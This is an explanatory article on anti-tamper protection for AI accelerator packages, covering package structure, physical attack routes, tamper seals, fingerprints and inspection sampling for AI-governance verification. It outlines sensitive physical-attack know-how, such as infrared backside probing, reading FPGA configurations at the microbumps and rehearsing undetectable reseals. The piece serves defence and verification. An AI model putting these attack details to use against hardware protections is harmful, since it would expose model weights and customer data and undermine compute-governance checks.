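# Physical fingerprints and anti-tamper meshes for chip packages

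## The package, the ways into it, and what a protection can do

Anti-tamper protection for chip packages is a branch of hardware security. It covers the coatings, sensors and measurements that reveal when someone has opened a chip's housing, and the circuits that destroy the chip's secrets when that happens. The idea predates chips, as some mechanical cipher machines were built to erase their key settings when the case was opened. The chapter *Tamper Resistance* in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* traces the history from these machines to the small armoured computers in which banks keep the keys for customers' PINs, and then to smartcards and phone chips.

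An AI processor in a data centre holds a company's model and its customers' data, often in a building that someone else owns. Chipmakers protect the model and data with confidential computing, a mode in which the processor encrypts what it sends out so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The data are unencrypted inside the package, the assembly that holds one or more dies (a die is a single piece of silicon with circuits on it), their wiring, a substrate and usually a lid. A factory solders the whole package to a circuit board. Keeping the contents secret depends on the package staying shut, or at least on somebody noticing when it is opened.

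### From the circuit board to the cold plate

Rubin, the data-centre graphics processor (GPU) that NVIDIA presented in detail at the start of 2026, is the example used here because it has nearly every feature that makes a modern package hard to protect.

The circuit board is at the bottom, joined to the package by a grid of solder balls that carry power in and data both ways. For Rubin, NVIDIA lists data rates of 3,600 gigabytes per second to other GPUs over its NVLink connection, 1,800 to the neighbouring central processor and up to 256 over PCIe, the standard expansion bus. The substrate above the balls is a stiff laminate whose copper layers spread the silicon's fine contacts out to the board's coarser grid. Substrates have become large, and the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis gives 70 by 105 millimetres for one of Intel's server processors, about a third more area than a playing card.

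The interposer is a thin wiring layer that sits on the substrate and connects the dies above it to one another. The simplest kind is a slice of silicon with copper wires on it and vertical connections through it. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, also sells a version in which small silicon bridges inside a coarser wiring layer carry the densest die-to-die connections. That version went into volume production in 2024 at 3.5 times the reticle limit, or about 3,000 square millimetres. The reticle limit is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, roughly 26 by 33 millimetres.

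Microbumps attach the dies to the interposer. These solder joints are typically 30 to 60 micrometres apart. According to SemiAnalysis, Intel has validated a spacing of 36 micrometres for its bridge-based packages. A square grid at that spacing has about 770 joints per square millimetre. Nearly all traffic between dies goes through joints like these.

*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes what sits on the interposer: two compute dies that are each about as large as the reticle limit allows, smaller dies for input and output, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack is twelve memory dies high, and together the stacks hold 288 gigabytes. The compute dies lie face down, so their front, the side with the transistors and wiring, faces the interposer. The die backside, which is bare silicon, faces up.

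The parts above that carry heat away and stiffen the package. A thermal interface, a layer that fills the microscopic gaps between two surfaces, carries heat from the die backside to the lid. Another carries it from the lid to the cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it. In Rubin the upper interface is liquid metal, and a gold layer on the lid protects it from corrosion. A package this size bends as it heats up and cools down because its materials expand by different amounts. To limit this bending, called warpage, the lid comes in two parts and has a separate stiffener. Chu and colleagues put Rubin's maximum power at 2,300 watts, against 1,000 to 1,400 for Blackwell, the previous generation. Most of that heat leaves through the die backside, so anything a protection adds there is in its path.

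### Three directions of access

Someone with the package in hand can approach it from below, from the side or from above.

From below, through the solder balls and the substrate, the exposed thing is traffic that leaves the package. Vendors have put most of their effort here. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe 256-bit encryption on every path into and out of the GPU in confidential mode. There are gaps even so. In the eight-GPU mode of the older Hopper generation, traffic between GPUs over NVLink travels unencrypted; Blackwell encrypts it. Memory that sits on the board, outside any package, is a known weak point too. After researchers reported an attack through probes on that memory's wiring, AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, because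 physical attacks are out of scope for its system of encrypted virtual machines. (Engineers also call such a probe an interposer. In what follows the word means only the wiring layer under the dies.)

Power also enters from below, and a chip's power draw varies with what it computes. IBM filtered the supply line of its 4758, the leading bank security module of the early 2000s, to keep these signals from getting out. To go deeper from below, an attacker has to cut into the substrate that supplies the chip. The chip can't keep running through much of that cutting, but this may not matter to an attacker who only wants to swap a part.

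The edges of the dies, the gap under the lid, and the wires that join the dies to one another and to memory are exposed from the side. Ordinary memory chips connect to the processor over exposed traces on the circuit board, while HBM sits in the same package as the processor and connects through the interposer. *BOLT* (2025), a design for hiding which database records a program looks up, relies on this difference, and so does NVIDIA. In its account of confidential computing on the H100, a Hopper GPU, NVIDIA describes on-package HBM as "considered secure against everyday physical attack tools" and leaves it unencrypted.

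That sentence depends heavily on the word "everyday". Nertney and Mandakolathur list basic physical attacks as in scope for NVIDIA's confidential mode and sophisticated ones as out of scope, and opening a package seems to belong with the sophisticated ones. Against a person with better tools, only a lid, some adhesive and the difficulty of the work protect the model on the H100's memory wires. The work is very difficult. A stack of Rubin's HBM4, for example, has 2,048 data lines, each carrying up to 10.8 billion transfers per second.

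An attacker who comes in from the side might also exchange a part. Designers increasingly build processors from chiplets, smaller dies that they combine in one package and may buy from different vendors. *InterPUF* (2026) describes a scheme by which the chiplets on an interposer authenticate one another. Its threat model includes counterfeit parts and tampering with the package.

Removing the cold plate, lid and thermal interface exposes the backside of the die from above, with the operating transistors behind it. Encryption at the package edge doesn't protect against access from this side, because the die must decrypt its data before computing with them and also holds the keys.

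### Why the backside is open

The silicon backside of a chip looks like a dull mirror, but near-infrared light can pass through it. Silicon absorbs a photon mainly when the photon lifts an electron across the band gap, which takes about 1.12 electronvolts. Photons with wavelengths longer than about 1,100 nanometres carry less energy than that, so they pass through. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, puts the change from opaque to transparent between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres and estimates that silicon 0.3 millimetres thick still transmits about 10 per cent of the light at 1,000 nanometres.

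Huang wanted device owners to be able to check, without unsoldering the chips, that nobody had added circuitry to them. He used infrared lamps and a consumer camera with its infrared filter removed. The pictures show memory blocks, input and output drivers and the texture of the logic, but not single logic gates, because the light limits the resolution to about a micrometre. They also show only the layout. Reading the values that a working circuit handles takes far more expensive equipment, of the kind that laboratories use to analyse failed chips.

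Huang notes that manufacturers of flip-chip packages, in which the die is mounted face down, already thin and polish the back of the die to improve cooling. This also allows very clean images through the back of the die. The point matters a good deal for AI packages because their chips run hot and need the cooling.

Designers of secure chips have long put a shield in the die's uppermost metal layer, a fine pattern of wires that detects cuts. When the die is mounted face down, that layer is at the bottom, so light from above reaches the transistors without crossing the shield, as TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains. An attacker can use the same path to cause faults with a laser. Light sensors on the die are a weak remedy. According to *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), which covers protecting the keys that lock a chip's logic, conventional photosensors fail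 to trigger during optical probing because the beam acts on the silicon by heating it. That fits the physics above, since silicon photosensors respond to electrons freed by light, and light at these wavelengths frees hardly any.

### Two cases from AMD

Both cases concern field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the customer defines by loading a configuration file. The file is often valuable, and customers encrypt it.

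Some of AMD's larger FPGAs consist of several dies side by side on an interposer. These devices treat the connection between their dies as an internal interface, so a person who takes the package apart and reaches the microbumps can read back the configuration unencrypted. *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices*, which AMD published in July 2025, describes this weakness and a mitigation that the company believes protects against it.

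The flaw came from a natural assumption that wires inside the package are inside the device. That would have been sound if something had monitored the package. A protection's boundary is the closed surface it watches, and here nothing watched the surface the designers had chosen. NVIDIA makes the same assumption about HBM on the H100, so both designs depend on a lid that nothing guards. HBM is still harder to read than an FPGA's configuration because its memory connection is so wide and fast.

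The other case involves optical probing of AMD's 7-series FPGAs. Seven academics showed that it could recover decrypted configuration data from encrypted files, and in February 2026 AMD responded with *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus*. AMD called this a physical backside attack and placed it outside the threat model for those chips. In September AMD published *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)*, on a finding by the researcher Antonio Saavedra. This time the data leaked while the chip was reloading part of its own configuration. AMD believes the exposure applies in principle to other 7-series and Zynq-7000 devices that decrypt and reload their configuration in the same way. It again ruled the attack out of scope, because the attack needs unrestricted access to the backside and specialised equipment.

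How well this evidence applies to newer chips is debatable. The 7-series chips use a 28-nanometre process and Rubin a 3-nanometre one, so an infrared spot about a micrometre across covers many more transistors on Rubin, which should make it harder to pick out one signal. The demonstrations establish that the silicon itself is no barrier, but not that someone could read a current AI chip this way.

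In its September bulletin, AMD suggests that customers who face a higher risk of physical attack consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures, and coatings or potting (a solid block of resin around the electronics) that make it harder to reach the die. This shifts the problem from the chipmaker to whoever builds or buys the system.

### Evidence, detection, response

AMD's two adjectives describe different things. Tamper evidence is a lasting trace of an opening that a later inspection can find. It needs no power, but it is useful only if somebody checks for it. Couriers once carried paper cipher keys in "tattle-tale containers" that would show such a trace. Tamper detection uses a sensor to register an opening automatically. Tamper response is what the device does next, such as erasing its keys or disabling itself.

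Early bank modules used the simplest form of detection and response. Their makers ran the key memory's power supply through switches on the lid, so that lifting the lid would cut the power and erase the keys. Maintenance crews triggered this every time they changed the batteries, and staff then had to reload the keys. Cutting the power also does not always erase the keys. *Tamper Resistance* reports that below about −20 °C this kind of memory can hold its contents for several seconds without power. It also reports that in one module, the same master keys had been used for so many years that they had burned into the memory, and about 90 per cent of the relevant bits reappeared at power-up.

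A temperature alarm is the obvious countermeasure, but a device that destroys its keys when it freezes cannot travel by ordinary freight, because aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C. Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay and found that they no longer worked when they arrived. A false alarm means that a protection reports tampering on an intact package, and a miss means that it fails to detect real tampering. Making a sensor more sensitive generally reduces misses but increases false alarms, and for an AI processor a false alarm may mean losing a working machine.

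Many protections rest on a fingerprint, a measurement of random physical features that identifies one object and changes if someone alters the object. An everyday example is a dab of glitter nail varnish over a laptop's screw. The flakes settle at random, nobody can reproduce the pattern, and turning the screw cracks the varnish. The owner photographs the dab before a journey and again afterwards, then compares the two photographs. The first photograph is the enrolment, the trusted measurement used to check later ones. If someone has already tampered with the screw by then, the enrolment records the tampered state as normal. Two photographs of an untouched dab will never match perfectly, since the light and the angle differ, so the owner has to decide how much difference to accept.

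A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a hard-to-copy fingerprint that a device uses to identify itself or to produce a secret key. Identification often works by challenge and response. A verifier sends an input (the challenge), the device's physical structure determines the output (the response), and the verifier checks the response against a record. Attackers who collect enough challenge-response pairs can train a model to predict the rest, so the chiplets in *InterPUF* mask their responses before sending them.

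Producing a key is the more interesting use for tamper protection. The device measures the structure each time it starts and computes the key from the measurement, so it doesn't need to store the key when the power is off. Because the measurement is noisy, the device also stores helper data, which it uses to correct the reading and get the same key each time. If someone has drilled through the structure, the reading is wrong and the device can't recover the key. This protection needs no battery or alarm circuit. Its weakness is that helper data that can correct for the drift of an ageing package will also correct for a small enough hole.

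A PUF inside the package can detect an opening only if the features it measures lie on the boundary that an attacker has to cross. One that measures tiny variations between transistors identifies the die very well, but it may produce the same output after someone has lifted the lid.

### Four families of protection

The protections that follow fall into four families: coatings, signatures, mesh covers and mesh envelopes. Coatings are layers on the outside of a package or over its seams, and many contain random particles that a camera can record, much like the nail varnish. They mostly provide evidence. Signatures need little or no added material, because an instrument measures how the package itself responds to radio waves, electrical signals or X-rays and compares the result with the one recorded at enrolment. Meshes are dense patterns of conducting tracks whose resistance or capacitance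 changes when someone cuts or touches them. A mesh cover closes over one side of a module, while a mesh envelope is a foil wrapped around the whole module. In a capacitive envelope, the foil can itself act as the PUF. Meshes are the usual way to detect tampering and respond to it.

Shields built into the package sit closest to the silicon. *Defense-in-Depth* describes several for the die backside, including a detector that monitors silicon thickness, an opaque layer, and microscopic pyramids that scatter a laser beam. An opaque layer alone is a modest obstacle because acid or polishing removes it, so the designer has to make the chip's operation depend on the layer being there. AMD's Versal TR chips, announced in November 2026, go further, with a second die full of sensors covering the whole backside.

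## Specifying the protection: what it must show, to whom, and around what

Which of these families suits an AI processor depends on what its owner, its customers or a regulator need from it. "Tamper-proof" is not a usable specification by itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making tampering impossible for any relevant attacker within that attacker's abilities and budget, so the term has no meaning until the attackers are listed. A usable specification states what the protection is for, which attackers it must resist and which surface it monitors. The purpose has to be settled first because it determines whether a broken seal counts as a success or a failure.

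### What the protection is for

Tamper evidence is enough when an inspector will come back and the person who might tamper has something to lose. For example, it works for a regulator checking whether a company reported its training runs honestly, because if the company opens a package, the trace will still be there at the next visit. Evidence does much less for a cloud customer whose model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) were in the package, because the attacker already has the weights by the time anyone finds the trace.

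The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, covers both situations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a device that would let AI developers prove things about their computing, such as that they trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing how they did it. Each accelerator (a processor such as Rubin) would share an enclosure with its memory and a small open-source "guarantee processor" that checks the data and instructions going in and out. If someone tampered with the enclosure, a circuit would erase the secrets on the accelerator and the guarantee processor, including the private key that signs the device's claims. The design keeps this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

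In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking claims about past computing, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. Promises about future computing need stronger protection, because a government that openly leaves a treaty doesn't mind leaving broken seals behind. The enclosure therefore has to disable the accelerator permanently before anyone can bypass the guarantee logic or extract its keys.

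The right response to tampering also depends on the purpose. To keep data secret, the device must erase the data and the keys, and other people need to find out, or the compromised accelerator may go back into service. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device send a frequent "all OK" signal and that somebody investigate if it stops. To prevent further use, the device has to damage itself. Charged capacitors, which a third party could add to existing designs, could send an excessive voltage into the chip. Antifuses, one-time switches that a high voltage closes, would have to be part of the chip from the start. The most experimental option is a film of nanothermite, a reactive material that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits.

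An enclosure that serves as a PUF, and so loses its key when someone opens it, falls between tamper evidence and tamper response. Deriving the key may take seconds, but some attacks call for a reaction within milliseconds, so Petrie and Aarne would pair the enclosure with active sensors. The key also passes through registers and wires whenever the device rebuilds it, and a probe could read it there. Losing the key stops an attacker from using the accelerator only if the key unlocks something the accelerator can't run without, such as its firmware. An attacker who got that firmware once could revive every device, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

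Of the 25 design goals that Petrie and Aarne list, the ones on cost, cooling and false alarms constrain the enclosure most. As a rough guess, they put the tolerable extra cost at 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary use, 5 per cent where a regulation demands the protection and 20 per cent where the protection has high-level backing. The enclosure should ideally work with both air and liquid cooling without adding much thermal resistance, and false alarms should be rare. They give no figures for thermal resistance or the false-alarm rate, so a buyer has to set those limits.

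Thermal resistance is the temperature rise per watt, so at Rubin's 2,300 watts, a layer that adds a thousandth of a degree per watt makes the die about 2.3 degrees hotter if all the heat crosses it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that for false alarms, the fleet matters more than the single device. If each accelerator's sensor raised one false alarm in a hundred years, a fleet of 100,000 would still have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. Each would require an inspection if the protection only leaves evidence, but the operator would lose an accelerator each time if it blows antifuses.

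### Who might attack

Attackers differ in what they can do and in how much they mind being discovered. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts them into three tiers by capability.

Commercial actors, the lowest tier, want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They mostly look for weak firmware checks and flaws in the licensing logic, and Ansari thinks signed firmware, with signatures enforced at start-up, can in principle stop them. Well-resourced groups outside government, the middle tier, can recover keys by measuring a chip's power draw or electromagnetic emissions, and can disturb its supply voltage as it checks a licence. Nation states have laboratories for analysing failed chips, where they can open packages, place needles on internal wires and rewire circuits with a focused ion beam, a tool that removes and deposits microscopic amounts of material.

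Ansari concludes that protection doesn't have to be perfect. For the lower two tiers, getting round it should cost more than complying. For states, an attack should leave traces that inspectors can find later, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on nuclear material. This conclusion depends on the claim that laboratory attacks don't scale, because even a rich state can't economically edit thousands of chips one by one. Ansari worries more about a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging, which would spread to a whole production run. A package fingerprint doesn't protect against this, because it is enrolled after the backdoor is already in place.

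The scaling argument holds for limits on use, where a cheat needs many chips, but not for secrets. Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker who wants data may need to compromise only one device, and a state has the resources to do that. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for laboratories that must protect models from the most capable governments, assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It requires tamper protection wherever an accelerator handles unencrypted data, including the compute cores and memory, and lets each organisation choose the mechanism. It also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with X-ray imaging, material analysis and electrical tests.

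O'Gara and colleagues add the other dimension, using a classification from earlier work by Onni Aarne and others. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covert setting, they will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In an open setting, they spend heavily and don't care whether they are discovered. Evidence of tampering can deter the first two kinds of attacker but not the third, however good the seal.

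Buyers often specify a certification level instead of an attacker, usually from FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which has four levels of physical requirements. According to AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a primer on the standard, level 1 requires only production-grade components with a standard protective layer. Level 2 adds tamper evidence and a covering that hides the internal workings. Level 3 adds a strong or hard enclosure that resists probing through its openings, and a circuit that erases unprotected keys as soon as it detects tampering at a removable cover or door. The module must also either protect itself against abnormal operating conditions or pass rigorous tests under them. Level 4 extends tamper detection and response to the entire enclosure and requires protection against both abnormal operating conditions and faults that an attacker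 induces.

These levels fit an AI package imperfectly. The opacity rule covers visible light, but an attacker at the die backside uses infrared. Individually numbered seals are mandatory only from level 3, so at level 2 an attacker might replace a seal with a new one of the same type without being noticed. At level 3 the alarm protects doors and covers, so someone who drills through a wall meets hard material but possibly no sensor.

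Level 4 closes that gap, but few products have reached it. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any. They expect this kind of protection would need changes to fit an accelerator's shape and heat. Thiergart and colleagues require FIPS 140-3 level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, but set no level for the accelerators.

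The edition of the standard named on a certificate also matters. Under the schedule from NIST, the US standards institute, certificates for the older FIPS 140-2 moved to a "Historical List" after 21 September 2026. The modules keep running, but Allison, in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, quotes NIST's definition of historical modules as ones that federal agencies "should not include" in new procurements. An old certificate still shows that a laboratory once tested the enclosure, but it is a poor basis for a new government contract.

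### How many inspections are enough

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that the world already has millions of AI chips and that inspecting all of them frequently would be infeasible. They propose that inspectors check a data centre's hardware thoroughly at the outset, then return to check random samples, hardware that the operator has repaired or changed, and sites that the other party asks to see.

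The arithmetic of random samples is simple. Suppose an attacker has altered a fraction *f* of a large fleet, and an inspection notices an altered unit with probability *d*. A unit picked at random is then both altered and noticed with probability *fd*, so one inspection finds nothing with probability 1 − *fd*. If inspections are independent, all *n* of them find nothing with probability (1 − *fd*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one altered unit is therefore

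P = 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*

With 1 per cent of the fleet altered, 90 per cent detection and 300 inspections, P is about 93 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent takes about 510 inspections. The size of the fleet doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 inspections give the same P for 100,000 accelerators as for a million.

A mediocre inspection method can work well if it is applied to enough chips. If 1 per cent of the fleet has been altered and a quick photograph reveals only half of the alterations, 600 photographs give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. That is slightly better than 300 careful examinations that reveal 90 per cent of alterations. Sampling works poorly when tampering is rare. If the attacker altered only 0.1 per cent of the fleet, 300 careful examinations would succeed about 24 per cent of the time. If the attacker altered a single accelerator among 100,000, the chance would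 fall below 0.3 per cent. Sampling therefore suits rules about large-scale computing but offers almost nothing to someone whose secrets are in one package.

The weakest assumption is that inspections succeed or fail independently of one another. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, Cankaya notes that attackers can rehearse on replicas and use only the methods that worked on them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that they have found a way to reseal a package that no inspector would notice, and that inspectors otherwise notice every alteration they examine. Detection still averages 90 per cent, but 300 inspections now succeed only about 86 per cent of the time, and no number of inspections can raise that above 90 per cent. Adding a different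 kind of measurement would help more than enlarging the sample.

If an inspection wrongly flags 1 per cent of intact units, 300 inspections produce about three false alarms, compared with an average of 2.7 genuine detections in the first example. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. Inspections deter cheats less if they can blame a finding on a malfunction, but treating every malfunction as cheating would wreck the agreement. Cankaya wants both sides to settle in advance how they will escalate an investigation until they find the cause. For packages, this could mean a quick check on many units, then a slower, more decisive one on those that fail.

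### Where to draw the boundary

The protected surface can enclose anything from a die to a rack. This comparison draws mainly on Petrie and Aarne:

| Boundary | Attack surface | Repair | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Smallest, but memory and the wiring between dies lie outside | Nothing to open; a fault means a new package | Longest, because it needs new silicon |
| Package | Small; takes in memory and interposer | Staff replace the whole package | Long if the chipmaker builds it in, shorter for an added coating or a fingerprint |
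| Board | Adds power circuits, connectors and cables | Staff swap the board or open the enclosure | Long if built in, shorter as a retrofit |
| Tray | Several accelerators behind one surface, with more cables and coolant lines crossing it | One fault can interrupt several accelerators | Short if the tray keeps its standard size |
| Rack | Largest; one breach exposes dozens of accelerators | Faults are frequent, so it needs spares inside or regular opening | Also short, with little change to each accelerator |

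A small boundary requires more encryption, because everything that leaves it is exposed. For the H100, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take computing effort equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's capacity, and encrypting all HBM traffic about 11 per cent. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated circuits could reduce them, but the difference is a reason designers would rather have the memory inside the boundary. A larger enclosure around a smaller one also helps, since it makes it harder to bring a focused ion beam or a probe up to the die.

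The need for repairs supports the same conclusion as the table. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware faults caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions, so at most about 360 came from hardware. That is roughly 0.15 a year for each accelerator, 0.6 for a tray of four and 11 for a rack of 72. Many such faults don't require opening the enclosure, but their rate grows with the number of accelerators inside. One option is to seal in spare accelerators and leave failed ones unrepaired. Petrie and Aarne think this works better where accelerators all connect through central switches, as in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, than in the grid that links Google's processors, where one failed device disrupts the routes around it.

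Protecting a larger boundary is clearly faster than building protection into the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding protective hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that older accelerators would stay useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Together, that is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the chipmaker starts. They estimate 1 to 3 years for a best-effort tamper-evident enclosure around existing accelerators. Built-in protection would have missed their goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 even if work had begun when they published. Harack and colleagues also favour boundaries beyond the chip, partly because these can cover older hardware that lacks its own protection.

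Cooling affects all of these choices, because a boundary must either pass between the die and the cold plate or enclose the cold plate and let coolant through.

A larger boundary doesn't reduce the number of inspections by much. Someone who needs 1 per cent of a fleet's computing power must open about 1 per cent of the boundaries, whatever their size. Inspectors therefore still need to visit roughly 300 of them for the same odds, and each visit to a rack takes longer than a visit to a package.

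### Relying less on the package

Cankaya doubts that seals and fingerprints can provide enough protection on their own. The working paper describes a system by which rival states could check each other's AI computing without new chips. Devices on the network cables would record cryptographic digests of the traffic, and auditors would later recompute random samples. PUFs and tamper-evident seals would be welcome, but never as the only layer. Cankaya expects that complete assurance against a highly capable adversary, whose abilities nobody fully knows, is unlikely in the near future and may never be possible. The system would therefore rely on people and cameras to continuously monitor who enters a data centre, which devices they touch, the cabling and the outer perimeter. Inspectors would also check seals from time to time.

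This works well against rehearsed attacks, because even a perfect reseal doesn't help an attacker who is on camera. It is also quick, with a target of weeks or months, and Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10 per cent of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 per cent. But it depends on guards the worried party trusts. A cloud customer who fears the data centre's operator has no such guards, and cameras in a data centre can't cover a package in transit or in a repair shop. A fingerprint can cover those gaps, which is probably its best role in a system like Cankaya's.

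*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the defence into the silicon, which would leave less for the package to protect. Thousands of small security blocks would sit throughout the compute die, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. Every block starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorises the chip, and they return a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, which falls by one with each operation until it reaches zero and the logic stops. To run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

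Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari considers this transistor budget tight, because real products use a good deal of area to resist power analysis and voltage disturbances. That objection is only partly right, because Petrie's main design stores just a public key, so power analysis has no secret to recover. Even if the other countermeasures tripled the size of every block, 10,000 blocks would take only 1.5 per cent of the transistors.

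The design needs new silicon, so it can't help with accelerators already in use. Petrie still lists secure enclosures among the defences against physical tampering. The design also controls only whether the chip runs. The model's weights still travel between the memory and the compute dies, and they are no better protected from someone who opens the package of a licensed chip.

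## Coatings and randomized optical fingerprints

Opening a package damages it, and the cheapest protections make that damage very hard to repair exactly. Glitter nail varnish on a laptop screw works this way, and the engineered versions follow the same steps. A technician mixes small irregular particles into a clear adhesive or resin and spreads it across a seam, where the particles settle at random before the material hardens. A camera photographs the patch under lamps at fixed angles. Software picks out features, such as the positions of bright spots, and compares them with those recorded at enrolment. Moulding compound, the hard plastic cast around many chips, already contains filler particles, so in principle it could supply the pattern without an added layer.

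### Tags for counting missiles

The technique matured in arms control. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed reflective-particle tags so that inspectors could count a rival's missiles. The tags had to stay secure for years while a government with strong reasons to copy them had unsupervised access. A data-centre operator under an AI treaty would have the same access.

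Tolk (1992), in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, describes the tag as flakes of micaceous hematite, a shiny iron mineral, in a clear adhesive that a technician paints onto the object. Each flake reflects light to the camera only when the lamp is at certain angles, so moving the lamp produces a different set of bright spots. The reading device takes a picture with the lamp in each of at least two positions. Software removes the background, aligns each picture with the enrolled picture for the same lamp position, and subtracts one from the other. It compares the light energy left in the difference with the energy in the originals, and repeats the alignment and subtraction until the match stops improving.

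Don Bauder, who started the work at Sandia, gave the reason for using several angles. He held that a forger can duplicate any pattern made to a design, any surface feature and any two-dimensional pattern, however complicated. The hardest thing to copy is a random pattern in more dimensions. A good photograph of a tag might match under one lamp, but it would fail under the next because its spots wouldn't change. Smartt, McDaniel and colleagues, who worked on a later contactless reader at Sandia, say the equipment measures the precise positions and orientations of the particles.

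The equipment also has to compare the images. Tolk found that experienced inspectors could reliably match instant prints of the tags, which look like photographs of a starry sky, but couldn't tell whether one "constellation" had moved slightly, as it might in a careful counterfeit. The tag reader must return to within about a millimetre of its earlier position, or the reflections change too much.

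An attacker who can't copy a tag may try to move it. Tolk therefore wants the adhesive to grip so firmly that it breaks into small pieces when peeled. A random pattern inside a container's wall would be better still because it would be virtually impossible to move, and patterned moulding compound would have the same advantage.

Merkle, Horak and colleagues (2010) describe the Sandia product as both a tag and a seal. A patch in the middle of a package lid works only as a tag for the lid, because an attacker could lift the lid, work underneath and glue it back with the patch intact. To work as a seal, the patch has to cross the joint between the lid and the substrate wherever someone could get a blade in.

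### Laser speckle

In *Physical One-Way Functions*, Pappu (2003) also used arms-control tags as an example to motivate a more sensitive kind of fingerprint. Pappu's token was a piece of clear epoxy, 10 by 10 by 2.5 millimetres, containing glass spheres. A laser beam scatters from sphere to sphere inside the token, and light that has taken different paths interferes to form a grainy pattern called speckle. A camera records the pattern and software reduces it to 2,400 bits.

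The pattern is sensitive because it depends on the length of every light path. If light travels an average distance *l* between scattering events in a token of thickness *L*, and the beam has a cross-section *A*, moving roughly *A*/(*Ll*) scatterers produces an unrelated pattern. In Pappu's token *l* was about 0.1 millimetres, so moving about four scatterers per square millimetre of beam is enough.

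Pappu enrolled 576 bit strings from four tokens. Strings from different places or different tokens differed in half their bits on average, as random strings would. When Pappu measured the same place again, the strings differed in a quarter of their bits. The two distributions crossed at 41 per cent, which is the natural threshold. After Pappu drilled a hole about half a millimetre wide and one millimetre deep, the new string differed from the enrolled one in 46 per cent of its bits. The test would have caught the hole by a small margin, but this was only one hole in one token. Much finer holes might have stayed below the threshold.

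The same sensitivity makes the token hard to read. Moving the beam by 60 micrometres or turning the token by a tenth of a degree was enough to change the string completely. A fixture can hold a small token that precisely, but a package that bends as it warms up is much harder to align with a laser.

### Telling wear from tampering

A patch on a working machine changes even if nobody touches it, so the comparison has to allow for wear. *Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses* (Wilson, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes RAPTOR, a neural network trained at Purdue University to tell wear from tampering. The fingerprint is a scatter of gold particles, 75 nanometres across, left when a drop of liquid dries on silicon. In a dark-field microscope, which collects only scattered light, the particles appear as bright spots on black. Software finds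 the centre and radius of each spot and calculates the distance between every pair. RAPTOR takes the 56 largest spots, uses their radii to match old spots to new ones, and classifies the change as natural or malicious.

The group cut about 2,400 particles out of 40 real microscope images and pasted them at random positions, with rotations, distortions and noise, to make 10,000 artificial images. They used these to train the software that finds the spots. The tampering test used points generated by a program rather than photographs. To represent natural wear, the program displaced the points at random, typically by 5 per cent of the image width. To represent tampering, it displaced them by up to 10 per cent, opened a tear along a random line and filled the gap with new particles at the original density. In this worst case, the filling matched the edges of the gap exactly.

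RAPTOR classified 97.6 per cent of the simulated cases correctly. A simpler method, which averages the distance from each particle to its nearest counterpart, reached 91.2 per cent, and one that uses only the largest such distance reached 54.9 per cent, barely better than chance. Earlier work had reported 100 per cent for a measure similar to the average one, but under milder tampering. These scores depend heavily on the attacker the researchers assume.

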